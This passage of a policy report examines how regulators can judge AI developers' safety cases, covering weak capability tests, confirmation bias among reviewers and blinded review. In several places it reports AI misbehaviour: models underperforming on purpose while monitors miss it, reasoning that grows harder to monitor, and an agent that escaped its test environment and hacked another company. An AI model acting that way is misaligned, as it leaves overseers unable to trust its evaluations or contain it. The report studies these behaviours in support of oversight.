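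Even an 11% detection rate could expose sandbagging if false alarms were rare. The fall in accuracy amounts to roughly 64 of the 400 questions, so a monitor that caught a tenth of them would raise about six alarms. A monitor with a detection rate of zero could not expose the pattern this way. These experiments measure what Astra can do when instructed and do not show that it sandbags by choice. OpenAI also found that Astra could not hide the long reasoning that hard mathematics problems require, so the monitoring gap is probably limited to tasks the model can do with little written reasoning.

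Anthropic reported that its monitoring found no sandbagging by Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. As with the coding model's clean reasoning record, this is strong evidence only if the monitoring would usually catch a sandbagging model. OpenAI's detection rates don't apply to Anthropic's monitors, so a regulator would need to ask Anthropic for its own rates, measured on models instructed to hide what they were doing.

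### Making developers declare their assumptions

Every limit described so far corresponds to an assumption that a developer makes, often without stating it, when it argues from test results to safety. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose that regulators require developers to publish these assumptions and justify them to outside experts. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic AI risk, when they wrote the paper. For a model that already exists, they identify three main assumptions and consider whether a developer could justify each:

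| Assumption | For misuse by people | For harm by a model acting on its own |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has considered every relevant route to harm | Possibly, with help from experts | Much harder, because a model may notice routes that people miss |
| A model that fails the test tasks would also fail the dangerous ones | Possibly, with enough knowledge of the field | Unclear how, because a model may succeed in ways people would not |
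| The testers brought out the model's full ability | Possibly, if they have better access than attackers | Unclear how, because the model may underperform on purpose |

The difference between the columns seems justified. A tester with the model's weights and a version without refusals can reasonably expect to do better than a criminal using the public product. No similar comparison exists for a model acting on its own, where the tester has to find the limit of what the model can do. OpenAI's sandbagging results make the last assumption harder to defend in 2026 than it was in 2024.

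Barnett and Thiergart list seven more assumptions for developers who forecast the abilities of future models. One is that warning signs will appear early enough for the developer to stop before a model gains a dangerous ability. They thought nobody could robustly justify this assumption, and recent results support their doubt. In an OpenAI test with 22 software targets resembling parts of OpenAI's own systems, Sol broke into one and Astra into ten. Another assumption is that evaluators can forecast accurately. AISI has found that the length of hacking tasks models can complete is doubling faster than before, and that recent models exceeded its earlier trends.

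Listing the assumptions behind its tests would take a developer little work, since its safety staff should already know them. Justifying those assumptions would take more. The developer might have to give testers a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, pay for large amounts of computing and recruit specialists in each kind of harm. Expert review also takes time. Barrett's team spent four person-months on one DeepMind safety case. Publication could also alert criminals to new methods, so Barnett and Thiergart would let developers withhold details that are unsafe to release.

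The biggest drawback of Barnett and Thiergart's proposal, by far, would be its rule for failure. For high-risk systems, they want development to stop unless experts judge that the assumptions hold "with very high probability". By their own account, developers cannot currently meet that standard for models acting on their own. Applied strictly, the rule would halt frontier development wherever a developer relies on tests to rule out harm from such models, even when the models are safe. Barnett and Thiergart would accept this, because they put the burden of proof on the developer. Someone who thinks that monitoring and restrictions can make up for weak tests would consider a halt unnecessary.

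The duty to declare assumptions doesn't depend on that dispute. Barnett and Thiergart also argue, more modestly, that a developer who can't justify its assumptions should draw no conclusions about a model's abilities beyond the specific tests. A regulator could adopt that rule now and require other evidence for any broader claim. Under a duty to declare, OpenAI would have had to state its assumption that GPT-5.5's final safeguards would withstand new attacks, and AISI could have told the regulator that it had been unable to check this.

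## How prior positions affect which evidence is accepted

Two reviewers can agree on what a test found and still disagree about the developer's claim, because they started with different views of the risk, the developer or the method. Some of this disagreement is reasonable, but some comes from confirmation bias, the tendency to seek evidence that fits what one already believes or give it more weight.

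### Different starting points

A test result with a likelihood ratio of 3 should raise a reviewer's confidence in a developer's claim from 10% to 25%, or from 90% to about 96%. If the regulator requires 95% confidence, a reviewer who started at 90% will accept the claim and one who started at 10% will reject it, even though neither has made a mistake.

More independent results of the same quality bring these two reviewers closer to agreement. The table adds a third reviewer, who also starts at 10% but thinks the tests are almost worthless and gives each result a ratio of only 1.1.

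| Results so far | Starts at 90%, ratio 3 | Starts at 10%, ratio 3 | Starts at 10%, ratio 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 96% | 25% | 11% |
| 2 | 99% | 50% | 12% |
| 3 | 99.6% | 75% | 13% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 90% | 14% |

After four results, the gap between the two reviewers who agree about the tests has narrowed from 80 percentage points to 10. The third reviewer has barely moved and would need about 46 results to reach 90%.

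The third reviewer may be right that the tests are this weak, in which case 14% is the correct answer and the other two reviewers are too easily impressed. But if the low rating comes from disliking the conclusion, more tests of the same kind won't help, because the reviewer will mark those down too. A review team can find out which kind of disagreement it has by asking every member to write down a starting probability and a likelihood ratio separately. Members who differ only in their starting probabilities should ask for more evidence, while those who differ over the ratio need to discuss the test.

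### Experiments on students, referees and scientists

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) reported the best-known experiment on biased rating in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about capital punishment and chose 48 with strong, consistent views, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it does not. One study compared neighbouring states and the other followed murder rates over time, and the researchers varied which method went with which finding.

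The students rated both studies on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters of the death penalty thought the study that found deterrence was better conducted and more convincing, and opponents thought the reverse. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the procedure online with 118 people and found much the same pattern. The figures below are each group's rating of the study that found deterrence minus its rating of the other study.

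| | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| 1979, how well conducted | 3.1 | −1.8 |
| 1979, how convincing | 3.2 | −2.2 |
| Replication, how well conducted | 3.2 | −2.8 |
| Replication, how convincing | 4.1 | −2.2 |

Lord and colleagues also reported that mixed evidence drove the two groups further apart. After reading both studies, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour of capital punishment, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points further against it. This result has held up less well. The students reported their own change of mind, and all of them had read both studies, so there was no comparison group. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four further studies and again found substantial bias in the ratings, along with polarisation when people reported their own change. But according to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured attitudes before and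 after has found polarisation. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (Kuhn and Lao, 1996) describes polarisation as real but infrequent. Some apparent polarisation comes from people with no opinion forming a moderate one.

In three survey experiments, Guess and Coppock randomly gave people different amounts of evidence for or against a position. People moved towards the evidence whichever side they had started on. Velez and Liu, in *Confronting Core Issues*, caution that researchers know surprisingly little about how people respond when evidence challenges a deeply held attitude. Someone who has spent a career on AI risk, or on building AI, may hold such an attitude.

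People can rate an unwelcome study as poor and still change their minds a little because of it. This is only partly reassuring for a regulator, because a review consists largely of ratings. If a reviewer grades a test "weak" because of its conclusion, that grade goes into the record and influences others, even if the reviewer has privately become less sure of their original position.

In the 1979 experiment, details about a study also seem to have given students reasons to dismiss a result they disliked. After seeing only the headline result of the study that found deterrence, opponents reported moving 0.4 points towards capital punishment. After they had also read about the study's methods and the critics' objections, which a careful reviewer would study too, they reported having moved 0.9 points away from capital punishment. The replication does not confirm this pattern, because opponents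 there reported moving slightly away after the headline alone.

Professional training doesn't remove the bias. In 1977 the psychologist Michael Mahoney sent 75 referees of a behavioural psychology journal versions of one manuscript about whether rewards reduce people's interest in a task. The versions had the same methods section but different results. Referees whose version supported the view common in their field rated the methods 4.2 out of 6 on average, while those whose version contradicted it rated them 2.4. Mahoney had also accidentally left a small error in the manuscript. About 71% of the referees with unwelcome results noticed it, compared with 25% of those with welcome ones. There were only about 15 referees per version, all from one journal, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, the referees who missed the error could presumably have found it if they had looked as hard as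 those who noticed it.

Jonathan Koehler found a similar effect in 1993. He studied one group of science graduate students, whom he had led to hold beliefs about made-up research questions, and another of parapsychologists and their critics. Both groups rated studies more highly when they agreed with the findings. The effect was larger for general judgements, such as overall quality, than for specific ones, such as whether the researchers had assigned participants to groups properly. This suggests that a regulator should ask reviewers narrow questions ("did the testers remove the model's refusal training?") before asking them to judge a test's overall quality.

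### When a surprising result should count against a study

Koehler also pointed out that some of this may be rational. If a kitchen scale shows that a cat weighs 40 kilograms, the owner should suspect the scale.

Suppose two reviewers agree that a study has an 80% chance of being sound. A sound study gives the right answer 90% of the time, and a flawed one is no better than a coin toss. The study finds that a model is unsafe. A reviewer who was 90% sure that the model was safe would have expected that finding from a sound study only 18% of the time (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9), so for this reviewer:

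P(sound | finding) = (0.8 × 0.18) / (0.8 × 0.18 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 0.59

The reviewer is right to lower the chance that the study is sound from 80% to 59%. A colleague who was 90% sure that the model was unsafe should instead raise the chance that the study is sound from 80% to 87%. Different ratings of the same study therefore don't prove that anyone is biased.

The mistake is to use the adjusted rating to weigh the same finding again. Both reviewers should give the "unsafe" finding the likelihood ratio it had before either of them saw the result, about 4.6 in favour of the model being unsafe. If each recalculates the ratio with their own adjusted rating, it falls to 2.8 for the reviewer who expected a safe model and rises to 5.5 for the colleague.

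Suppose a second, equally good study finds the model safe. The two studies should cancel out and leave the reviewers at 90% and 10%. If both reviewers count their priors twice, the more trusting one ends at about 95% and the more worried one at about 5%. The balanced evidence has moved them further apart, and each can give a plausible reason for distrusting the study they disliked. They could have avoided this by agreeing on the ratio before they knew the result.

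### Glyphosate and the rules of evidence

Agencies can build a prior position into their rules about which studies count. In 2015 the World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), which has no regulatory powers, classified the weedkiller glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates pesticides, concluded that it was "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans".

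In 2019, the agricultural economist Charles Benbrook tried to explain the split by counting tests of whether glyphosate damages genetic material. He compared the tests companies had submitted to the EPA with those in the published literature.

| Substance tested | Company tests finding damage | Published tests finding damage |
|---|---|---|
| Glyphosate alone | 1 of 52 (2%) | 35 of 52 (67%) |
| Commercial weedkillers containing it | 0 of 43 | 49 of 65 (75%) |

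The EPA relied mostly on the company tests and IARC on the published ones. The EPA's analysis covered only 51 of the 118 tests IARC considered in its main tables.

The EPA and IARC each had reasons for the evidence they used. Companies test under standard protocols and laboratory rules, and they must give the EPA the underlying data, which academics rarely do. The EPA also argued that its evidence was broader, with 15 acceptable animal cancer studies against IARC's eight. IARC uses publicly available evidence so that outside scientists can check it.

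The agencies also answered different questions. IARC asks whether a substance can cause cancer at all, while the EPA asks whether it is likely to do so at the doses people receive. The EPA concentrated on glyphosate alone and on ordinary exposure through food. IARC gave heavy weight to commercial products containing glyphosate and included farm workers with higher exposures. The agencies could therefore have reached different conclusions even if they had rated every test the same way.

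Still, the gap between 2% and 67% for the same chemical needs explaining. Companies may choose test designs that are unlikely to find harm, which makes their negative results weaker evidence of safety than they appear. Positive results from academics are also weaker evidence of danger, because journals prefer to publish them and academics may try unusual doses or species until something happens. Benbrook, who has testified for people suing over glyphosate, blames the companies more. In 2022 a US appeals court held that the evidence did not adequately support the EPA's conclusion about cancer and that the agency had departed from its own guidelines. The EPA withdrew its decision but stood by its scientific findings.

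Publication does not guarantee that a study is independent. In 2025 a toxicology journal retracted a much-cited 2000 review that had found glyphosate safe, because of evidence that employees of Monsanto, the manufacturer, had helped write it.

Both agencies were following rules they had adopted before they looked at glyphosate, so none of this proves confirmation bias in either. But the rules have the same effect as a biased rating, because another hundred company tests would do little to persuade IARC, and as many academic papers might do little to persuade the EPA. AI regulators could easily end up with the same division, because the European Commission can demand confidential test results from developers, while academics see only what is public. Rerunning a random sample from both sets of tests would show which is less reliable, and would do more to resolve the disagreement than excluding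 one set by rule.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and touched a very hot pipe. The aircraft's safety case, finished the year before, should have identified this danger.

BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did most of the work, and a Ministry of Defence project team completed it. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the official review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

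Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led that review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". In its executive summary, reposted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he describes how each organisation failed:

- BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the one that probably destroyed XV230, and deliberately did not tell its customer how many remained.
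- The project team did not read BAE's reports carefully. It later classed the fire risk as "tolerable".
- QinetiQ signed off the work without having read any of BAE's reports.

Haddon-Cave traced much of this to a shared belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. But many of those years provided little evidence about the conditions in which XV230 was flying, because British Aerospace had fitted the permanent refuelling system only in about 1989 and the RAF began using the aircraft more heavily in the late 1990s. There had also been warnings, including a ruptured hot-air duct on another Nimrod in 2004.

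In the Nimrod case, a prior belief made the whole job seem unnecessary, so people didn't read the evidence. That makes it an imperfect example of biased rating, which requires reading the evidence first. This effect may be the greater danger for people who review AI systems too. A regulator that has approved five models from the same developer without incident may read the sixth safety case less carefully. *Probative Blindness*, a paper on safety work that reveals nothing, warns that an organisation's beliefs can diverge from reality even while it puts great effort into safety.

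Haddon-Cave listed a dozen faults in military safety cases in a speech he gave as a judge, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). One was that they had become "self-fulfilling prophesies", arguing that an aircraft was safe without examining why it might not be. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", to focus attention on managing risk instead of assuming safety. He also endorsed two York academics' suggestion that the case should argue "the risks are controlled" instead of "the system is safe".

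*MASSC Issue 3*, the Military Aviation Authority's manual on air safety cases, keeps the term "safety case" and still calls for a main claim along the lines that the aircraft is "acceptably safe" for a given operation. But it also calls for independent assurance and requires the authority to review and formally accept the case for an aircraft in service. Reviewers have to ask about the main areas of concern and about any risk controls that look weak. As long as someone reads the answers, these questions should make it harder to hide open hazards.

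### Does a safety case bias its reviewers?

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the problem is the safety case method itself. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011), she defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. Her slides, *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, say that engineers can always find some argument that a system is safe, even when it isn't. People whose goal is to prove safety will concentrate on the evidence for it. She concludes that regulators should not certify a system on the basis of such an argument.

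Leveson's objection applies to reviewers as well as to the developers who write safety cases, so independent review might not correct the problem. In a mailing-list exchange among safety engineers, Andrew Rae summarised her view that a safety case leads the regulator to adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence, when the regulator should act as an adversary. Barrett's team had a milder version of this problem when it tried to list routes to harm independently after everyone on the team had read DeepMind's paper.

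Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist, replied in the same exchange, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (Ladkin, 2014), by asking why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs don't suffer from the same bias "in spades". Many of those engineers are employed by the manufacturers, and they work under detailed rules instead of safety cases. An engineer in a related thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, had noticed no difference in the way good assessors worked under the two systems, and knew of companies that presented the same case for the same equipment in both. This is only one engineer's impression, but a researcher could use such cases to check whether assessors under one system raised more objections.

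Peter Wilkinson, a safety consultant, wrote the fullest reply to Leveson's paper, a review with the same title, *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. He argues that she is right about confirmation bias but wrong to suppose that nobody had thought of it. He says this bias is why the British and Australian offshore oil regimes put so much emphasis on rigorous challenge by the regulator. He also says that regulators in both countries have had higher status and better pay than their American counterparts, and that Leveson gives too little attention to their role. He found no support for her statement that industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates.

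Wilkinson knows these regimes well, having worked for the British offshore regulator for ten years and been the main architect of the Australian one. He shows that the regimes are meant to challenge the operator's argument, but he doesn't show that the challenge works. Nimrod also had an independent adviser on paper, but that adviser was a contractor without a regulator's power to refuse permission, so Nimrod doesn't refute Wilkinson either.

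Leveson's use of the Nimrod accident is harder to defend. She says in her slides that the investigation placed primary responsibility for the accident on the use of safety cases. But Haddon-Cave wrote that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have prevented the loss, and in 2017 he still called safety cases "invaluable" when properly used. The accident shows how prior positions affect the reading of evidence, since critics of safety cases can cite it as proof that the method fails and supporters can cite it as proof that people failed to follow the method.

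The evidence that could settle the dispute mostly doesn't exist. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, found very little serious research into whether safety cases improve safety. The main study of their effectiveness relied on earlier literature and on interviews with practitioners about their own experience. Major accidents are rare, companies don't share their safety cases, and nobody has funded controlled comparisons. Wilkinson relies on a British review that found good support for the idea that safety cases help companies identify hazards, but that review also collected perceptions. The British offshore accident statistics he cites begin in the late 1990s, several years after the safety case rules came in, so they don't allow a before-and-after comparison.

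Although Habli, Alexander and Hawkins belong to the safety case community, they call the criticism about confirmation bias credible. They want researchers to write down rival theories of what safety cases do, including unflattering ones, and look for observations that would distinguish between them. One rival theory might be that writing the case mainly makes engineers feel confident. The experiment in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) tested whether the notation engineers use affects the structure of their argument, but not whether reading a safety case makes reviewers more lenient. An experimenter could test for leniency by giving some reviewers the developer's argument and others only the underlying evidence, then comparing the faults they find.

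Developers could change how they write safety cases. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) accepts much of Leveson's criticism and proposes that engineers stop after each layer of the argument to look for reasons it might be wrong. In its example of an insulin pump, the main claim is that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use", which Hawkins treats as a question to investigate rather than a conclusion to prove. The paper illustrates the method but doesn't test whether it finds more faults. Still, the method takes little effort and gives reviewers a record of which doubts the engineers considered and when.

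Checking a design early matters because people become less willing to change their views as a project nears completion. Leveson and Thomas (2023) argue in *Certification of Safety-Critical Systems* that engineers who wait until the end to check a design have a strong incentive to look for small patches that they can argue are "safe enough". An AI developer with a trained model and a release date has the same incentive.

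### The 2023 exchange about AI risk

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, tested whether a long and careful exchange would bring people who disagreed about AI closer together, as it should if they disagreed mainly because they had read different arguments. The study, published in March 2024, involved 22 people over eight weeks. Half were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, and half, mostly experienced forecasters, were not. They read each other's arguments, debated them, and looked for questions whose answers might change their minds.

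The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell only from 25% to 20%, and the unworried group's rose only from 0.1% to 0.12%. The most useful question they found for narrowing the gap was whether an evaluator such as METR would report by 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. By the participants' own estimates, learning the answer would have closed only about 5% of the gap.

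The two groups expected fairly similar things in the next few years and disagreed mainly about the longer term. Their disagreement is hard to resolve with tests because both sides can predict the same results and keep their beliefs. Part of the disagreement came from broad assumptions, such as how quickly the world usually changes.

The size of the gap explains some of the stubbornness. In odds, 20% is about 200 times as high as 0.12%, so an unworried participant would have needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200 to reach the worried group's estimate. Shared evidence can also widen the gap at first. A result with a ratio of 3 in favour of danger would move the unworried group from 0.12% to 0.36% and the worried group from 20% to 43%. Both groups would have updated correctly, but the gap in percentage points would have about doubled.

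The participants made these forecasts three years before OpenAI's agent escaped its test environment and hacked another company, and some have probably changed their minds since. But the exchange still suggests that a regulator can't count on a panel of experts to agree if it meets for long enough. It also suggests that the choice of panel could decide the result. A regulator that picked its reviewers from only one of the two groups would get a clear answer, but the other group would probably have given the opposite one.

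### Value choices that look like methods

Prior positions also enter a safety case through decisions about how to score a test. In OpenAI's test of GPT-6 Astra's laboratory knowledge, for example, the score depended on how the company counted the questions that the model refused to answer:

| How refusals count | Astra's score | Compared with experts (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| As wrong answers | 63% | Below |
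| Left out | about 86% | Above |
| As correct answers | 90% | Above |

The middle figure follows from the other two, since refusals must have made up about 27% of the questions. Readers could conclude that Astra was less capable than an expert if they saw only the top row, or more capable if they saw only the bottom row.

In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (2026), policy writer Maria Federica Martino Lena uses OpenAI's decision to count refusals as successes to show how a value choice can look like a technical one. She points out that the decision reflects whether the company would rather overstate a dangerous ability or miss it. She considers OpenAI's choice defensible, and it is the cautious one. But the system card doesn't identify it as a choice, and another developer could count refusals as failures without appearing to have done anything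 unusual.

She gives two more examples. The first is OpenAI's release of Astra after reporting that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI treated the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard. Better science might measure how much monitoring had weakened, but it could not determine how much weakening is acceptable. The second is Anthropic's decision not to give the UK's AI Security Institute early access to Mythos 5.1, which she treats as a matter of corporate discretion. This second example is less convincing because the White House had reportedly asked American companies to hold back new models until the US government had tested them.

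Martino Lena proposes that the EU's AI Office keep a public list of the points in a model's life at which developers have to make choices, from identifying risks to monitoring after release. At each point, a developer would state what it had decided and on what principle. The Office would not dictate the decision, but it could compare developers and ask those that consistently differed from the rest to explain why. She wants this in the next revision of the EU's Code of Practice. At present, companies largely decide for themselves which choices to mention.

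The proposal would help most with choices that outsiders can't easily detect. If the regulator owned the list, it would also gain some control over the agenda, because a developer could not avoid a question by leaving it out of its report. But a developer could fill in every entry with a bland sentence, turning the list into the kind of paperwork that Haddon-Cave complained about. The regulator could also know that a developer made a choice without knowing whether it mattered. The AI Office could deal with both problems by requiring the result under each reasonable alternative, as in the table above, because nobody needs to argue about values if every alternative leads to the same conclusion.

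Better testing would also eliminate some of the choices. OpenAI would not have had to decide how to count refusals if it had tested a version of Astra trained without them. Before regulators accept that a developer had to make a choice, they should ask whether it could have measured the answer instead.

### Burden of proof and criteria fixed in advance

When evidence doesn't settle a question, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. A safety case puts it on the developer. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act puts much of it on the Commission, which needs grounds for serious concern before it can ask a company to reduce a risk. If the evidence leaves everyone 60% confident that a model is safe, the developer loses if it has to make a safety case, but probably wins under Article 93.

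The burden of proof can be written as a probability. Let *H* be the harm from approving an unsafe model and *B* the benefit lost by refusing a safe one. If *p* is the probability that the model is safe, approving it is the better choice when

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

If approving an unsafe model is as bad as rejecting a safe one, the threshold for approval is 50% confidence that the model is safe. If approving an unsafe model is 19 times worse, the threshold is 95%. When a catastrophe is possible, it could be thousands of times worse, and almost no test available today would be strong enough to satisfy someone who began with serious doubts.

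Priors still matter when the burden of proof is on the developer, because a trusting reviewer will reach 95% confidence sooner than a sceptical one. A regulator can show how much a decision depends on them by calculating how confident a reviewer would have to be beforehand to accept the claim. If the threshold is 95% and the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 3, only a reviewer who was already about 86% sure of the claim should accept it. With a ratio of 20, a reviewer who began at 50% could accept it too. A regulator that published the first calculation would be admitting that its approval rested mostly on what it believed before seeing the evidence.

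The threshold should be set before anyone sees the results, because a reviewer or developer who knows the score can always find a reason to move the pass mark a little. Hawkins begins by defining "adequately safe" for his insulin pump as every hazard having been reduced as low as reasonably practicable, though "reasonably" is still open to argument. A regulator of AI models could be more exact. Before the developer runs a test, the two sides could agree how to count refusals, what score would refute the claim, how strong the evidence would be if the model passed, and what to do if the test breaks down. Anthropic's tests of autonomous work broke down in this way when Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of the scale, and the company then relied on a survey of 16 employees. An agreed fallback would have made it harder to choose a replacement that was likely to produce a reassuring result.

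Fixed criteria cover only the dangers that somebody thought of, so a reviewer who finds something alarming outside them must be free to act on it. The regulator can allow exceptions as long as the reviewer records the original criterion, the reason for departing from it, and whether they already knew the result. Criteria can also be biased from the start, since a sceptic may set a pass mark that no model could reach and a developer may set one that its model has already passed. Asking people from both camps to agree on the criteria would expose such bias more effectively than asking either camp to be fair. Even if they disagree, they will be arguing about the standard before either side knows which standard would favour its position. Withholding the results, or the developer's name, from reviewers would address the bias more directly.

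## Blinded review

Blinding means withholding information from a reviewer, a developer or a model so that it cannot influence the result. Medical researchers, forensic laboratories and academic journals all use some form of it. No AI regulator appears to have announced that it uses blinding. AISI, a government institute without legal powers, has run a blind experiment, but the experiment tested detection methods on models AISI had altered and did not judge a developer's safety case.

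### What to withhold, and from whom

| Withheld information | Bias this removes | How to do it | How it leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's conclusion, from reviewers until they have judged | Reading the evidence to fit a known answer | Release the evidence first and the developer's interpretation later | Public announcements, or summaries that hint at the answer |
| Reviewers' findings, from one another | Following the first or most senior opinion | Collect written findings separately before any meeting | Conversations and shared documents |
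| The developer's identity, from reviewers | Trusting or distrusting a company because of its reputation | Have someone outside the review remove names | Writing style, product details, the names of in-house tests |
| The presence of a planted flaw, from reviewers | Taking more care than usual during a test | Have someone outside the review insert the flaw and keep the answer | Flaws that look artificial or contradict public documents |
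| The test set, from the developer | Training or adjusting the model to pass | Write new questions and keep them private | The developer's servers, which receive the questions during the test |

Reviewers can grade each test and estimate the remaining risk before they see the developer's own assessments. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, a paper by Barrett's private team, recommends this order and recommends that reviewers work alone before any group discussion. Hiding the developer's overall conclusion would achieve little, because every safety case concludes that the system is safe enough.

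Test questions are hard to keep secret after their first use. A regulator that queries a model on the developer's servers reveals the questions to the developer, so it must write new ones for the next test or run the test somewhere the developer keeps no logs. Hiding a test from the model is harder still, since models often recognise tests.

### Clinical trials

The best evidence that blinding matters comes from medicine. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, collected 21 trials with 4,391 patients. In each trial, some assessors knew which treatment a patient had received and others did not, and both groups judged the same yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a wound had healed.

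The researchers compared odds ratios, which here are the odds of failure with the new treatment divided by the odds without it. A lower ratio makes the treatment look better. On average, the unblinded assessors' odds ratios were 0.64 times the blinded assessors' (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96). Suppose a treatment has no effect, and blinded assessors see half the patients fail in both groups. With a bias of this size, unblinded assessors who also saw half the untreated patients fail would report a 39% failure rate with the treatment.

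Blinded and unblinded assessors agreed about a median of 78% of patients. Changing the unblinded verdict on a median of 3% of patients would have removed the bias. A regulator therefore shouldn't be reassured just because its reviewers agree with a developer's graders on most cases, since a few disagreements can change the result if they mostly favour the developer.

The size of the bias is uncertain. The ratio ranged from 0.02 to 14.4 across individual trials, so in some of them the unblinded assessors were less favourable than the blinded ones. An update by Salazar, Moustgaard and colleagues, *Empirical Evidence of Observer Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, covers 66 trials and lowers the estimated average exaggeration from 36% to 29%. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, pooled three studies that made the comparison within trials and found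 an exaggeration of 14%. With a 14% bias, the useless treatment would appear to have a failure rate of 46%.

Blinding probably matters most where assessors use judgement. Hróbjartsson and colleagues found a ratio of 0.55 for clearly subjective outcomes and 0.93 for moderately subjective ones, though the difference could be due to chance. AI reviewers make a subjective yes-or-no judgement when they decide from a transcript whether the model deceived a user. To blind them, an assistant could mix transcripts from the new model with transcripts from older ones and remove the labels. This would take little time, and the reviewers don't need to know which model they are reading.

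### Fingerprints and staged release

In forensic science, the concern is that information about a suspect affects how examiners see the physical evidence. Dror and Charlton (2006), in *Why Experts Make Errors*, gave fingerprint experts prints that they had already judged, without telling them so. According to a news report reposted by LCCSA, a London solicitors' association, six experts each examined eight prints, and for four of the eight they first received false information about whether the prints came from the criminal. Over the 48 trials, the experts reversed six earlier decisions, and four of the six experts reversed at least one.

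This is weaker evidence of bias than it sounds. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* says that examiners in an early experiment, apparently this one, changed 17% of their judgements after being given misleading context. That would be 4 of 24, which leaves 2 changes among the 24 prints shown without such context. A difference that small could easily be chance. The experiment is better evidence that experts are inconsistent.

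A separate test of five fingerprint experts found a larger effect. Each re-examined a pair of prints they had called a match about five years earlier, this time with misleading case information. According to The Psychologist, only one still declared a match, three said the prints did not match, and one could not decide. With only five participants and no comparison group, the test can't establish how common such errors are, but studies in other forensic fields have found similar effects. DNA analysts, for example, formed different opinions of the same sample when they knew a suspect had accepted a plea bargain.

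Forensic laboratories have responded by releasing case information to examiners in stages. The best-known version is linear sequential unmasking, in which examiners analyse the evidence from the crime scene before they see anything about the suspect. They then receive further information in a planned order, starting with the most objective and least likely to bias them. *Biased and Biasing* links the FBI laboratory's greater use of this approach to the case of Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer whose fingerprint the laboratory wrongly matched to one from the 2004 Madrid train bombings. Official investigators blamed the error partly on circular reasoning.

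Software can reveal information that staged release is meant to withhold. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* describes a fingerprint service that hides suspects' names and shows a database print only after the examiner has analysed the mark from the crime scene. The search software still displays a score for how well the two prints match, which may bias the examiner, and the service is considering removing the score.

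A regulator assessing an AI model could first give reviewers only the raw transcripts and a description of the test. The reviewers would record a grade before receiving the developer's scores and explanation. They could change the grade afterwards, but would have to keep the original and give a reason. The regulator would then know how much of the reviewers' confidence came from the evidence and how much from the developer's account of it.

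### Reviewers who know the author's name

*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) reports an experiment that the organisers of a computer science conference ran on their own reviewers. They divided the reviewers at random into two groups and assigned two from each group to every paper. Only one group could see the authors' names and institutions.

Reviewers who could see authors' names and affiliations were more likely than blinded reviewers to recommend papers by famous authors and from top universities and companies. Their odds of giving a positive review were 1.63 times as high for a famous author, 1.58 times for a top university and 2.10 times for a top company. If a blinded reviewer had a 30% chance of recommending a paper from a top company, a reviewer who could see the affiliation would have a 47% chance.

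The experiment can't show which group judged the papers better. Reviewers had also chosen which papers they wanted to review, and those who could see the names favoured top institutions at that stage too, so the two groups may have differed in more than whether they knew the names. *The role of author identities in peer review* notes that other researchers have raised concerns about the design. In an earlier experiment on 1,498 economics papers, knowing the author's name made no significant difference for the best and worst institutions but helped authors at middling ones. But a medical journal got a clearer result when it sent out an invented paper under the names of two eminent surgeons. Across 119 completed reviews, reviewers who saw the names were more favourable.

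Anonymity also often fails. Tomkins and colleagues cite software that identified who wrote anonymous papers with 40–50% accuracy, and 80% when an author had at least 100 earlier publications. In 2011 the American Economic Association announced it would end author-blind reviewing, partly because anonymity was hard to maintain and partly because reviewers could not check authors for conflicts of interest.

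### Blind tests of AI auditors

Blind tests of AI auditing usually start with a model that has a planted flaw, so that the organisers can check the auditors' answers.

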